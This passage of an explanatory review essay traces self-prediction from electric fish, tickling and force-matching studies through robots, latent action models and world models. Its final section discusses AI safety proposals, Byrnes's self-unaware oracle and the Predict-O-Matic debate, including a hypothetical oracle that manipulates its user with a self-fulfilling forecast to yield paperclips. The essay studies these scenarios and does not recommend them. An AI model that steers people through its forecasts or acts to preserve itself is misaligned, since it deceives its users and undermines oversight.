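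Some inputs to these neurons carry signals that follow the command at various delays. An input that is active just before the cell fires becomes weaker, and inputs active at other times become stronger. The inputs that coincide with the pulse's effect therefore change until they cancel it. In recordings reported in *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli* (Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell, 2018), cancellation took 10 to 20 minutes, or about 2,500 to 5,000 commands. If each command removed a thousandth of the remaining response, about 8% would be left after 2,500 commands.

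Enikolopov and colleagues also tested whether the cancellation helps a fish find prey. They scored how well an observer could detect a prey-like signal from a cell's firing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the pulses present, the score for one receptor fibre was 0.53, and it rose to 0.72 once a computer subtracted their average effect. The score for an output cell of the lobe was 0.84, and the same subtraction added only 0.03 because the circuit had already removed most of that effect. Detection was worse when the artificial pulses came at times unrelated to the commands. Drugs that disrupted the learning also made the fish themselves worse at detecting the signal.

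To predict the sensory input its own movement causes, a swimming electric fish needs information about its surroundings as well as a copy of its motor command. Wallach and Sawtell (2022), in *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, found that the same tail movement could strengthen or weaken the input to a patch of skin, depending on where the tank wall was. When a computer model of the lobe received only motor signals, it cancelled these effects poorly. It cancelled them almost perfectly when it also received either the wall's position or the electrical signals from the rest of the skin. In real fish, the lobe's output cells cancelled the effects of tail movement almost completely wherever the fish was.

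Learning from errors doesn't explain all of this accuracy, because evolution has apparently built part of the prediction into the fish. Testosterone lengthens a fish's pulse, so the corollary discharge has to shift to stay in time with it. *Hormonal coordination of motor output and internal prediction* (2023) reports much the same shift in fish with surgically silenced electric organs, which could not have learned it from their own pulses. In more recent recordings, described in *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026), Jarzyna and Carlson followed the signal through the whole circuit and found that changes due to hormones, development and evolution all first appear in the same small group of neurons.

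### Tickling and force matching

People find it almost impossible to tickle themselves. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) studied this with two robots in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*. Participants moved the arm of one robot with their left hand, and the second robot touched their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, intense and pleasant than a touch the robot made on its own. The touch became more ticklish when the experimenters delayed it or changed its direction relative to the hand's movement, even though the participants were still causing it.

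*Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* shows that a delay of even 100 milliseconds reduces sensory attenuation, the weakening of self-caused sensations. People can also learn to expect the delay. After enough practice, the delayed touch felt weaker and an immediate touch no longer did.

Force matching provides a more exact measure. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) asked six pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger, matching the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn. In a second experiment, a motor pressed on the left index finger of each of 12 participants, who then tried to reproduce the force. They pressed too hard when they used their right index finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues estimated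 that a force feels about half as strong when we produce it directly.

Part of the error might come from misremembering the first force. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, point out that memory should affect both methods equally, so the difference between them isolates the effect of prediction. They then compared two kinds of attenuation. If the brain subtracts a fixed 0.5 newtons, someone has to press with 1.5 newtons to match a force of 1, and with 3.5 to match a force of 3. If it divides the sensation by 1.5, matching a force of 1 still takes 1.5 newtons, but matching a force of 3 takes 4.5. The data clearly favoured division. Attenuation that scales with the force requires a prediction of how strong the touch will be, whereas a fixed subtraction requires only a rough expectation of being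 touched. Direct presses also varied more from trial to trial, as expected if the brain was using a noisy prediction.

### Mismatch signals in running mice

Georg Keller and colleagues looked in the visual cortex of mice for the comparison between predicted and actual sensation. A mouse runs in virtual reality, where its running speed sets how fast the scene moves past. The experimenters briefly stop the scene, for one second in *Antipsychotic drugs selectively decorrelate long-range interactions in deep cortical layers*. Many neurons respond strongly to the stop, but less when the experimenters replay it to a stationary mouse. Keller and colleagues interpret the difference as a prediction error, because during the stop a running mouse sees less movement than its running predicts.

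Jordan and Keller (2020), in *Opposing Influence of Top-down and Bottom-up Input on Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, recorded the voltage inside individual cells during such mismatches. Stopping the visual flow excited most cells in the upper layers of the cortex and inhibited a smaller group, but it inhibited nearly all the excitatory cells in the deeper layer 5. Cells that compare running with visual flow could respond like this if the two inputs push their voltage in opposite directions.

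However, in the usual experiment, the mouse in the replay condition differs in two ways: it has no control over the scene, and it is standing still. Suppose a cell fires five times whenever a pattern stops, and running doubles its response to any visual event. It will fire ten times in the running mouse and five in the stationary one without predicting anything. A fair test would compare two running mice, only one of which controls the scene. Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, showed mice patterns that moved independently of their running. Neurons still responded strongly when the patterns stopped, and more strongly if the mouse was running. After a reply from other researchers, Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, argued that the field needs a new definition of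 mismatch selectivity.

Earlier work described by Widmer and colleagues (2022) supports Keller's view. Mice raised without any link between their movements and what they saw had no mismatch responses until after their first exposure to a normal link. This suggests that the responses depend on learning how movement changes vision, although the unusual rearing might also have changed what the neurons respond to.

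### Movement without an efference copy

In active inference, the brain moves the body by predicting a movement that reflexes then fulfil, as in the chin-scratching example, rather than by sending a command to the muscles and a copy to the senses. For this to work, the brain must lower the precision of sensory signals indicating that the body is still. In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) argue that this loss of precision is also why self-caused sensations feel weak.

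The update rule shows why a system that fails to lower the precision of its senses would hardly move. Let 0 mean that the arm is still and 1 that it has reached its goal, and suppose the reflexes close the gap between the brain's estimate and the actual sensation. If the senses are nine times as precise as the intention, the estimate starts at 0.1, so the reflexes have only a small gap to close, and the intention may fade before the arm has gone far. If the intention is nine times as precise as the senses, the estimate starts at 0.9 and the arm moves quickly.

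Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that presses with a certain force. It pressed normally when their attenuation parameter was 6, but when the parameter was 2, it confidently inferred that nothing was happening and moved much more weakly. They compare this to the way athletes "choke" when they pay too much attention to a skill they normally perform without thinking.

Lower precision also makes the agent less certain about the forces it produces. Brown and colleagues assume that people report the force they are 90% confident about, modelled as the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. For an estimate of 2 newtons, that lower end is about 1.8 newtons if the standard deviation is 0.1 newtons and about 1.2 if it is 0.5, so the same force feels weaker when the agent is less certain. With this assumption, the simulation closely reproduced the force-matching results.

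A controller that works without a copy of its own commands has an advantage when outside forces interfere. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* compares an active inference controller of this kind, which pushes a block to a target, with a standard one that uses the copy to estimate the block's position. When an unexpected force acted on the block, the standard controller's estimates became wrong and the block drifted away from the target. The active inference controller compensated for the force because it corrects errors whatever their cause.

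Showing that motor areas influence sensory areas doesn't decide between the two theories. In the fish, the command alone changes activity in the electrosensory lobe, even when paralysis prevents any feedback. Defenders of active inference can reply that the same high-level expectation produces both the pulse and the prediction of how it will feel.

### Where the theories disagree

*Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* (Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2006) reports attenuation even when a person's fingers unexpectedly failed to make contact. This is a problem for the simplest comparator model, which takes a weak sensation to be a small prediction error, because the missed contact should have produced a large one. Bays and colleagues conclude that the brain weakens the touch in advance and does not wait to judge whether it was self-caused. Their result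 fits a comparator model in which the prediction, rather than the size of the error, weakens the sensation.

A forward model can't predict a touch that an experimenter delivers at random, but Brown and colleagues cite studies in which such touches also felt weaker during a movement, and even up to 400 milliseconds before one. Lower sensory precision would explain this, because it affects everything that arrives through the same channel. In its replies to reviewers, *Rapid learning and unlearning* attributes the effect to a different phenomenon, called gating. Gating suppresses any touch on a moving limb, whereas attenuation affects only self-caused touches and also occurs on a limb at rest. In the force-matching experiment, the left finger was at rest and the right hand was active in both conditions, yet only direct pressing produced strong attenuation. A general loss of precision during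 movement would not explain that difference, so Brown and colleagues would have to say that the brain lowers precision only for the effects it expects.

Some researchers have claimed that action makes predicted touch feel stronger. *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* tested this with 30 people, who moved their right index finger to trigger a tap on the left one. The right finger touched a sensor in one condition and only approached it in another. A difference between these conditions could mean that contact makes the tap feel weaker or that the absence of contact makes it feel stronger, so a third condition measured how the tap felt when people kept still. The experiment found no enhancement relative to this baseline.

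The theories also explain schizophrenia differently. People with schizophrenia reproduce forces more accurately than other people, which poor concentration or medication can't easily explain. On the comparator account, they predict the effects of their actions badly, so those effects seem to come from outside. This could help explain the delusion that someone else is controlling their actions.

Brown and colleagues propose that the brain fails to lower sensory precision. This failure alone would prevent movement, as in catatonia, where a patient may hold one posture for a long time. To move at all, the brain has to make its beliefs about the movement far more precise. They simulated this by raising precision at the higher levels about 55-fold (four log units). The agent then moved and matched forces accurately, but it also inferred an outside force pushing back against its finger. It inferred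 this force because its reflexes work only while the sensed force is below the predicted one, and with such precise signals the model had to account for the shortfall.

This account connects symptoms that the comparator model leaves separate, but the simulated delusion does not quite match a delusion of control. A person with that delusion believes that someone else is producing their movement, whereas the simulated agent believes that something is resisting it. Brown and colleagues think that people with functional movement disorders pay abnormal attention to their own movements, so they make the testable prediction that these people will match forces accurately too.

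### Does cancellation need a self-variable?

The fish has action-sensitive prediction. Its brain also has a pathway for other fishes' pulses, where the corollary discharge briefly blocks all input after each command. In paralysed fish, it blocked artificial pulses that arrived in that window. The circuit is therefore sensitive to a pulse's timing, not its source. Subtracting a prediction can even destroy the information that a self-variable would need. If the pulse adds 10 to a cell's activity and the prediction removes 10, the activity is the same as if there had been no pulse.

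The best candidate for a variable representing the self in the fish is the corollary discharge. Nathaniel Sawtell, quoted in the Kavli Foundation's *New Study in Electric Fish Reveals Brain Mechanisms*, likens such signals to an ID tag for self-generated input. The signal is active when the fish discharges but not when a neighbour does, and the fish uses it for communication, sensing and timing the next pulse. It indicates that the brain has issued a command, and it stays the same in a silenced fish that has produced no pulse. On a generous reading the signal does represent the self, but all three uses would work equally well if it meant only that a pulse was due now.

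In people, knowing that one caused a sensation is not enough to weaken it. The joystick users in the force-matching experiment knew they were controlling the motor, but they still felt its force at nearly full strength. However, Brown and colleagues cite evidence that attenuation disappears when people don't believe their movement caused the sensation. Human attenuation may therefore depend partly on a self-variable, but this evidence doesn't show that cancellation in general depends on one.

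Active inference doesn't settle the matter either. Brown and colleagues' agent has separate variables for internal and external forces, and it can confuse them, so it is closer to having a self-variable than the fish's circuit is. But the researchers put both variables into its model. They also note that the agent need not know that its actions fulfil its predictions, and that we, not the agent, interpret one of the causes as self-generated.

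Monkeys and young songbirds may do more than cancel the sensations they cause. In monkeys, neurons that respond to head movement seem to receive a cancelling signal only when sensations from the neck match the predicted ones. This would require a brain state that indicates a match, which is closer to representing "I did that" than subtraction is. Young songbirds learn to sing by comparing their own singing with a remembered song, and they learn badly if researchers destroy a group of neurons that carries motor signals to an auditory area. A bird that hears a wrong note should change its song only if it sang the note, so a record of who was singing would be useful to it.

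To find such a record in the electric fish, researchers could train it to swim left after its own pulse and right after an identical pulse from outside, with a short delay before it chooses. On some trials, they would have to block the fish's own pulse after a command and deliver an outside pulse a little later, so that a fish that remembered only the command would choose wrongly. If the fish succeeded, they would then find the neurons that store the answer and switch them on or off. If that changed the fish's choice but left the cancellation intact, it would be good evidence that the fish has a self-variable and that cancellation works without it.

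## Whether self-models emerge in networks and robots trained to predict

Artificial networks are easier to search than animals. To find a record of self-caused pulses in an electric fish, researchers would have to train the fish and then locate the right neurons. In an artificial network, they can read every unit, choose exactly what the network learns to do, and disconnect its actions from its input. They can therefore test whether a network that learns only to predict develops a self-variable, or needs some further pressure to do so.

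### A network that changes one of its own signals

In Ye's small recurrent network, some units follow the latest input while others change slowly. At first the network predicts four wave signals but cannot affect them. Ye then lets it act on one of the signals. At each step the network's state determines a number, and the program adds twice that number to the signal. The network still cannot affect the other three. The table gives the results of three tests, each using a slightly different version of the network.

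| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of prediction after the action is disconnected | Recovers to 74.8% of baseline | 57.2% when the "actions" had been random noise with matching statistics |
| How often a decoder detects "I acted recently" in the 50 steps after an action | 12.3% | 56.5% when the network also receives a trace of its past actions |
| How accurately a decoder reads "I am acting now" after training to encode it has stopped | 94.9% | 53.9% with matched noise |

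Ye concludes that the network needs a channel that reports its actions before it can represent them explicitly, and that a self-representation lasts only if it helps the network predict.

The disconnection test is weaker evidence than it looks because the two networks differed in how predictable the disturbance was, as well as in whether the network caused it. The noise had the same mean, variance and step-to-step similarity as real actions, so both networks lost an equally large disturbance. But a real action depended on the network's state, which the part of the network that makes predictions could use to predict the action. The noise came from outside the network, so that state didn't determine it. A fairer control would use an external disturbance that the network could predict as well as its own actions.

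### Why the network forgets that it acted

The decoder detected only 12.3% of the "recently acted" cases, even though Ye had added a training objective that penalised the network for failing to distinguish acting, having recently acted and being inactive. Making the action 50% stronger raised the figure by only 1.9 percentage points. A decoder that answered "recently acted" at random 12.3% of the time would also detect 12.3% of these cases, which suggests that this decoder found almost nothing.

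In this version of the experiment, an action changed the signal immediately and had no later effect. Once the network stopped acting, information about the action could not improve its predictions, which explains why training to minimise prediction error did not lead the network to keep it. The result therefore does not show what a network would do if its predictions depended on information about its past actions.

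The trace that raised detection to 56.5% is nearly enough to identify the period the decoder was meant to detect. At each step it keeps 95% of its previous value and adds 5% of the size of the current action. If the network has been acting with size 1 for a long time, the trace is close to 1. It falls to about 0.08 after 50 inactive steps (0.95⁵⁰) and to 0.006 after 100. A rule such as "inactive now, but the trace is above 0.08" would identify almost all of that period. The network still had to carry this information in its state, but it didn't have to learn that its actions were worth recording.

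The extra objective was also still in place. When Ye removed it in a related test, a decoder's average accuracy at recognising recent action fell from 80% to 70% (chance is 50%).

The 94.9% result concerns a different state, "I am acting now", in a version where actions took effect two steps late, so remembering recent actions was useful for prediction. Ye first trained both networks to encode this state, to accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%, then removed that training objective and ran them for another 5,000 steps. Only the network with real actions kept the encoding. Ye describes this as selection for useful representations, but all the connections were frozen during those 5,000 steps, so the network could not have been learning what to keep. Any selection must have happened earlier, while the networks were still being trained to encode the state. It would be more informative to keep training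 the network on prediction alone and see whether the encoding survived.

### What survives

Most of these results come from a single random seed, the number that sets a network's random starting conditions, so another seed might give different percentages. In several experiments, including the disconnection test, only the output layers learned, while the recurrent connections kept their random starting values. Ye is an independent researcher working alone, though the code is public.

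One result is consistent across seeds. Ye compared a predictor that receives the current action with one that doesn't, and the informed predictor's error was 84% lower on average over five seeds. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt this comparison from Ye's code and also found a clear advantage for the informed predictor across 40 seeds. But the program's design almost guarantees this advantage. It doubles the action before adding it to the signal, so unpredictable actions with a standard deviation of 0.5 add 1.0 to the uninformed predictor's squared error, while the signal's own noise adds only 0.0025.

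Han also gave the agent a rule for lasting learning that applied only to events that belonged to the agent, were caused by it, and mattered to it. Agents with the rule kept avoiding a harmful action after Han erased their memory of particular episodes. Agents without the rule, or with scrambled ownership labels, did not. This shows how a self-variable could be useful, but Han built in both the rule and the labels.

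Ye's work therefore suggests that a network can fail to keep a readable record of its past actions, even under pressure to do so, when prediction doesn't require one. It does not show that a self-variable emerges from prediction alone, because whenever a decoder could read the relevant state well, Ye had trained the network to encode it.

Training to reduce prediction error can even remove the need for a self-variable. In another experiment, on a two-dimensional grid, Ye used prediction error to train the network's choice of actions as well as its forecasts. The actions became almost constant, a small version of the dark room problem, because constant actions are easy to predict. If an agent always does the same thing, its contribution looks like a fixed feature of the world. To get varied, structured actions in the original task, Ye had to add a rule that made the program try four candidate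 actions and choose the one on which the informed and uninformed predictors disagreed most.

A more decisive experiment would train a network only to predict, while letting it and another agent change the same signal with delayed effects. If a decoder could then tell from the network's state who had acted, and altering that state changed the network's predictions in the right way, training on prediction would have produced something close to a self-variable. Ye added another agent on a single channel, but the decoder detected that agent's recent actions less than 3% of the time.

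### Robots that recognise their own movements

Robots can tell themselves from others if their designers give them the question to answer. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, placed a humanoid robot in front of a mirror. The robot did not know what it looked like, so it had to rely on movement:

1. The robot waves its arm left and right at irregular intervals, and its camera finds the largest moving patch in view.
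2. A classifier, trained beforehand, judges whether the visual motion fits the way the arm is moving.
3. If it fits, the robot spends up to 20 seconds learning to predict the patch's position from its joint angles.
4. It then keeps moving and adds up the evidence. Small prediction errors raise the probability that it is looking at itself, and large ones lower it.

Evidence of this kind accumulates quickly. If errors are Gaussian, an error of half a standard deviation lowers the log probability by 0.125 units, and an error of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5. After ten frames the difference is almost 44 units, which is overwhelming evidence.

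The robot recognised itself in all 100 mirror trials, ten at each of ten positions. When it faced a similar robot making the same movements at different times, it could not learn to predict the other arm's movements, and it correctly classified the arm as something other than itself. It also distinguished itself from a person trying to copy it. However, Lanillos and colleagues note that it would mistake a perfectly synchronised robot for itself.

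The robot's estimate that "this is me" is a self-variable in a limited sense, since engineers can read it out and the robot uses it to decide when to stop looking. But it did not emerge from prediction, because the designers chose the question, trained the classifier, and specified how the robot turns prediction error into an answer. They stress that their robot could not pass the original mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to find a mark on its own body.

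Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, take a similar approach in a simulation that writes digits. Their model compares the strokes it sees, and their timing, with those it intended. When it wrote a 9 and saw a 9, its estimate of its own agency rose quickly. When it wrote a 1 but saw a 3, the estimate rose a little, because the two digits begin similarly, and then stayed at about 0.2. Unlike the simulated writer of Friston and colleagues, this model can represent uncertainty about whether it produced what it sees. But Kahl and Kopp built in the agency estimate and an artificial signal marking which digit the model intended to write. Their simulation shows that prediction errors are good evidence about who acted, but not whether a system would use that evidence without being built to.

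### Searching for whatever the agent controls

An agent that doesn't know which part of its input is itself can search for the part that obeys it. Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, built a program that learns the Atari games Pong and Breakout from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. It picks the tenth of those values that change most and tests whether knowing its last action makes each one easier to predict. The score is

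log₂ [P(next value, given the last action and value) ÷ P(next value, given the last value)]

Suppose a paddle is equally likely to move up, move down or stay still, and the agent's action determines which. Knowing the action raises the probability of the right prediction from ⅓ to 1, which gives a score of log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. The opponent's paddle scores close to zero. MARTI-5 treats a value as part of itself if the value scores at least 1 bit on average, and discards the other candidates. To choose a move, it predicts the most valuable next state of the game and selects the action most likely to put its paddle in the position that state requires.

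After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 15.8 for an earlier version without a self-model and 3 for people. In Breakout it scored 50, while people scored 31 and DQN, a neural network from 2015, scored 168. DQN played both games far better than MARTI-5 without any explicit procedure for finding itself, so these games do not require one.

Pivovarov and Shumsky expect critics to say that MARTI-5 merely locates its paddle. They reply that nothing else in these games could be the self, and that the same method would find a richer self in a richer body. But the method finds whatever responds to the agent's actions, so it would count a lamp across the room as part of the self if pressing a button reliably turned it on, and would leave out a paralysed arm. MARTI-5 is also not an example of a purely predictive system discovering a self, because it learns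 from wins and losses and its designers built in the search for a self.

### What stays the same when the task changes

Engineers often give robots a separate model of their own body, which can help them adapt to damage. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for a self-model that forms without being built in. They reasoned that if a robot learns many tasks with the same body, whatever stays the same in its network across tasks should represent the body.

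A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, turn on the spot and bob up and down, repeating the sequence for 50 cycles. After each change of task, units that were active together were grouped, and the change in each group was measured. The largest group changed less than the rest, by about 17 percentage points on average. Robots that only learned to walk showed much weaker separation. The pattern also appeared in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

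To test whether the stable group mattered, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues froze it while the robot learned a new behaviour, and compared this with freezing an equal number of other units. Performance was better when the stable group was frozen, but by a median of only 1.6%. Damaging the stable group reduced performance more than damaging other units did, by a median of 0.6%. These effects went in the expected direction in just over 90% of resampled comparisons, and a rank-based analysis gave stronger support.

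The main difficulty is that the legged robots always moved on the same flat ground, with the same friction and gravity, so the stable group could represent these conditions just as easily as the legs. Changing the ground and the body separately would help to distinguish these possibilities. Even if the group does represent the body, it might not mark the body as the robot's own. The robots also learned from rewards, so the experiment does not test prediction alone.

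### Why prediction need not divide self from world

Research on learned representations gives a general reason to doubt that prediction will produce one variable for the self and another for the world. *Disentangling* a representation means giving each underlying cause its own variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that no method can guarantee this from observations alone without further assumptions about the models and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited data would not help.

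A simple case shows why. Suppose a camera image depends on the position of the robot's hand, s, and the position of a passing cart, w. These are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (s + w)/√2 and v = (s − w)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses them can recover s and w to draw the image, so it gives every image exactly the same probability as a model that uses s and w, and the two models have identical prediction errors. Yet only the model that uses s and w represents the hand with a single variable, because u and v each mix the hand with the cart.

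Knowing the robot's commands helps to distinguish the separated model from the mixed one. If a command of size a moves the hand by a and leaves the cart alone, then s changes and w does not, whereas u and v both change by about 0.71a. The mixed model can still predict perfectly, but it has to connect the command to two variables instead of one. A penalty for complexity would therefore favour the separated model. This gives Hohwy and Michael a reasonable reply, since complexity is part of free energy. But the reply depends on how the system measures complexity, and many networks have no penalty that counts connections.

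*CausalWAM* (2026) proves a related result for models that predict actions as well as observations. Without a preference for few connections, a model that fits the data well is guaranteed to include the real causes of an action, but it may also include irrelevant variables. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that commands also have to vary enough for a model to learn their effects. If a robot always raises its arm when the cart passes, it can't learn from experience what each contributes to the image.

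### Learning about actions from video

The problem is harder for a system that sees the results of actions but not the commands, as when engineers train robots on ordinary video. A common solution is a latent action model, which uses two networks. One compares two successive frames and produces a short code for what changed. The other uses the first frame and the code to predict the second frame. Engineers hope the code will represent the action.

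Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, for a simple linear version, minimising prediction error makes the code carry information about the background too. The network has to predict the new background as well as the arm's new position, and the code is its only source of information about the second frame. If a curtain moves while the arm does, omitting the curtain's movement from the code makes the prediction worse.

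They found the same problem in a larger model trained on robot videos. They took pairs of videos in which different robots made the same movement, and computed the code from one robot's first frame and the other robot's second frame. If the code represented only the movement, the model would have drawn the first robot in its new position. Instead, it drew something that looked like the other robot.

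Video alone sometimes can't show whether the agent or the world caused a change. If everything in the frame shifts to the left, the camera may have turned right or the scene may have moved left. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* that observation alone provides no principled way to decide which changes the action caused. They therefore train their model to describe all the visible changes, then use a small number of known actions to interpret those changes. They also point out that even a model that receives the actions need not explicitly represent the distinction between their effects and other changes.

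A predictor may also ignore actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) considers an agent whose action depends entirely on what it currently sees. The current frame then determines what happens next, so a model can predict perfectly without a variable for the action. A brain or robot with completely fixed habits would not need one either.

### Extra information that makes the separation possible

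Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, trained models on video of simulated bodies, with moving backgrounds and a shaking camera. Supplying the true actions for 2.5% of the data improved the resulting agents' performance about fourfold. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when the video includes changes the agent didn't cause, learning from video alone can require exponentially more data than learning from video with actions.

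Some methods do without action labels but need other information instead. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) shows that a model can recover hidden actions by comparing people who behave differently in the same situations, but the data must label which person was acting.

Other methods give the network the location of its body. *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (2023) supplies a mask that marks which pixels show the agent, and trains part of the network to reproduce the mask. *DEAR* (2024) also uses masks but doesn't train the network to reproduce them. *Ego-Foresight* (2024) instead has the network learn how the agent's movements relate to its visual input, and limits how much information the features representing the agent can hold. When the limit was loosened, these features separated the agent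 from its surroundings less well, possibly because they began to predict the surroundings too.

Designers can also build the division into the objective or the structure of a network. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) trains features to match things the agent can change one at a time. Iso-Dream, a system described in the survey *World Models* (2026), has separate parts for changes the agent can control and changes it can't, such as the movements of other cars.

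Many of these methods improve learning, so the separation is often useful. But control is only a rough guide to what belongs to the agent. A driver controls the car's speed but not their own blood type, and a robot with a broken motor still has to carry the arm it can no longer move.

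## Whether a system that only predicts can lack a concept of itself

A robot can find out which changes it causes by moving and watching what happens. A system that only reads text or watches recorded video can't do this, because nothing it does will change the recording. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought this could be an advantage. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Byrnes proposed building a system that learns about the world by prediction but forms no concept of "me". (In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions.)

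### A world-model with no "me" in it

Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world-model doesn't specially mark the system itself, its parts or its effects. The system he describes would take in a vast amount of data, such as all the text and video on the internet, and learn to predict whichever parts the training program hides. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that researchers were running an AI project on that computer, but it would not conclude that the project is "me".

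People would use a separate interface to search the world-model. They might ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years, then try the treatment it describes. Byrnes expected this to be safe, because a system that doesn't know it exists can't plan to preserve itself or manipulate its users.

Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective. The way training works supports a more precise version of this argument. If engineers fix a collection of text in advance, the best possible predictor is the one that matches how often each word follows each passage. Those frequencies don't depend on which system is predicting the text or where it runs, so a variable that stands for "I" can't reduce the error.

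The text may still describe the predictor, in which case a good predictor will model it like anything else. Byrnes imagines asking the oracle for a cure for Alzheimer's after newspapers have reported its success with cancer. The oracle might describe scientists in Mexico getting the cure from their oracle. The system now has a model of itself, but only in the way that Perry had a model of the messy shopper before he realised that he was the shopper. Byrnes suggests avoiding the complication by asking how people with no access to an AI oracle might find the cure.

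### Could anyone guarantee that the concept is missing?

One commenter replied that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. This is a good objection if the system's answers change the data it later has to predict, but it doesn't apply if the data is a fixed collection of text.

The same commenter's other objection is harder to answer: nobody knows how to build a self-unaware system, or how to tell in advance whether a system will be one. Engineers choose the procedure that searches for a good predictor, but they don't choose what the resulting predictor contains. Byrnes overlooked this in one of the original examples, an ideal computer that searches for the simplest program able to predict the whole internet. Byrnes later added a correction, acknowledging that the program the search finds might have a concept of itself even though the search does not.

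Byrnes replied by treating the problem as one of computer security. To learn what its actions cause, a system needs to know what it did (such as "I wrote 0 into register X") and what happened next. Another commenter suggested removing the effects from the data, but doubted that it would work. The commenter had worked for a company that removed personal details from customer records, and staff could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to keep information about the system's own processing out of its world-model.

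By August 2019, Byrnes thought that this might make the world-model worse, because a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. A system should give up a fact it learned from one unreliable website more easily than one it found in a hundred textbooks, so it has to keep some record of where its beliefs came from. That record needn't include a concept of "me", but it is the kind of information that Byrnes had wanted to exclude. Byrnes also came to think that an oracle could be safe without being self-unaware, and later lost enthusiasm for the approach.

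### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a start-up whose machine will predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that the machine can't be a passive observer if everyone uses it. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and drive the price up. Several forecasts might each come true if the machine gave them, so something has to determine which one it gives. The founder suggests picking at random, and the intern objects that this would leave the fate of companies and nations to chance.

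John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replies that a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. Its world-model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, but without special code the algorithm would have no reason to treat that machine differently from anything else. Maxwell calls such a system "dualist". The system also couldn't predict its own next forecast in full detail, because its model of itself would have to be incomplete.

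Maxwell thinks that looking for a self-fulfilling forecast takes an extra step. For example, a stock analyst believes that a company will still be overvalued next month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for a forecast that will still be true after people have read it. An ordinary predictor turns its data into a forecast without checking how the forecast would affect the outcome.

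In the comments on Maxwell's post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor that has to model itself would be simpler if it reused the machinery that makes its predictions, because a separate description of that machinery would repeat the same information. Maxwell answered that a compression program is no better at compressing its own source code than other files. Hubinger is probably right that a network would reuse its machinery if it had to predict its own output, but this doesn't give it a concept of itself. The simulated writer described by Friston and colleagues uses the same internal state whether it is writing or watching, and that state doesn't indicate who is writing. A predictor could likewise use its own machinery to predict any similar predictor, without marking one of them as "me".

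Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who showed that a crude third-person description can be enough to produce a harmful self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the machine believes that "the box on the desk" always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Its user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the user protects the records, which depends on the box's forecast. A low forecast would lead the user to neglect the digital records and rely on paper, which needs paperclips. The machine concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, and gives that forecast because it will be accurate. This makes its belief about the box true, without the machine needing to realise that it is the box.

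### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and nervous customers who read the forecast make the actual probability 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0 makes the probability 0.2, and a forecast of 1 makes it 0.7. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) calls a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it has been made. Here that requires p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the only accurate forecast is 0.4.

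Whether training reaches this value depends on what the forecaster learns from. In the table, publishing nothing is assumed to have the same effect as publishing a forecast of 0.

| How the forecaster learns | Forecast | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From old records, made before anyone published forecasts | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| From new records, retraining after each round of forecasts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
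| By searching for the forecast with the lowest squared error | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A forecaster trained on old records learns that bank runs happen 20% of the time. This rate is correct for the records but wrong once the forecaster publishes its predictions, because they change how often runs happen. Nothing in its training will show it this error.

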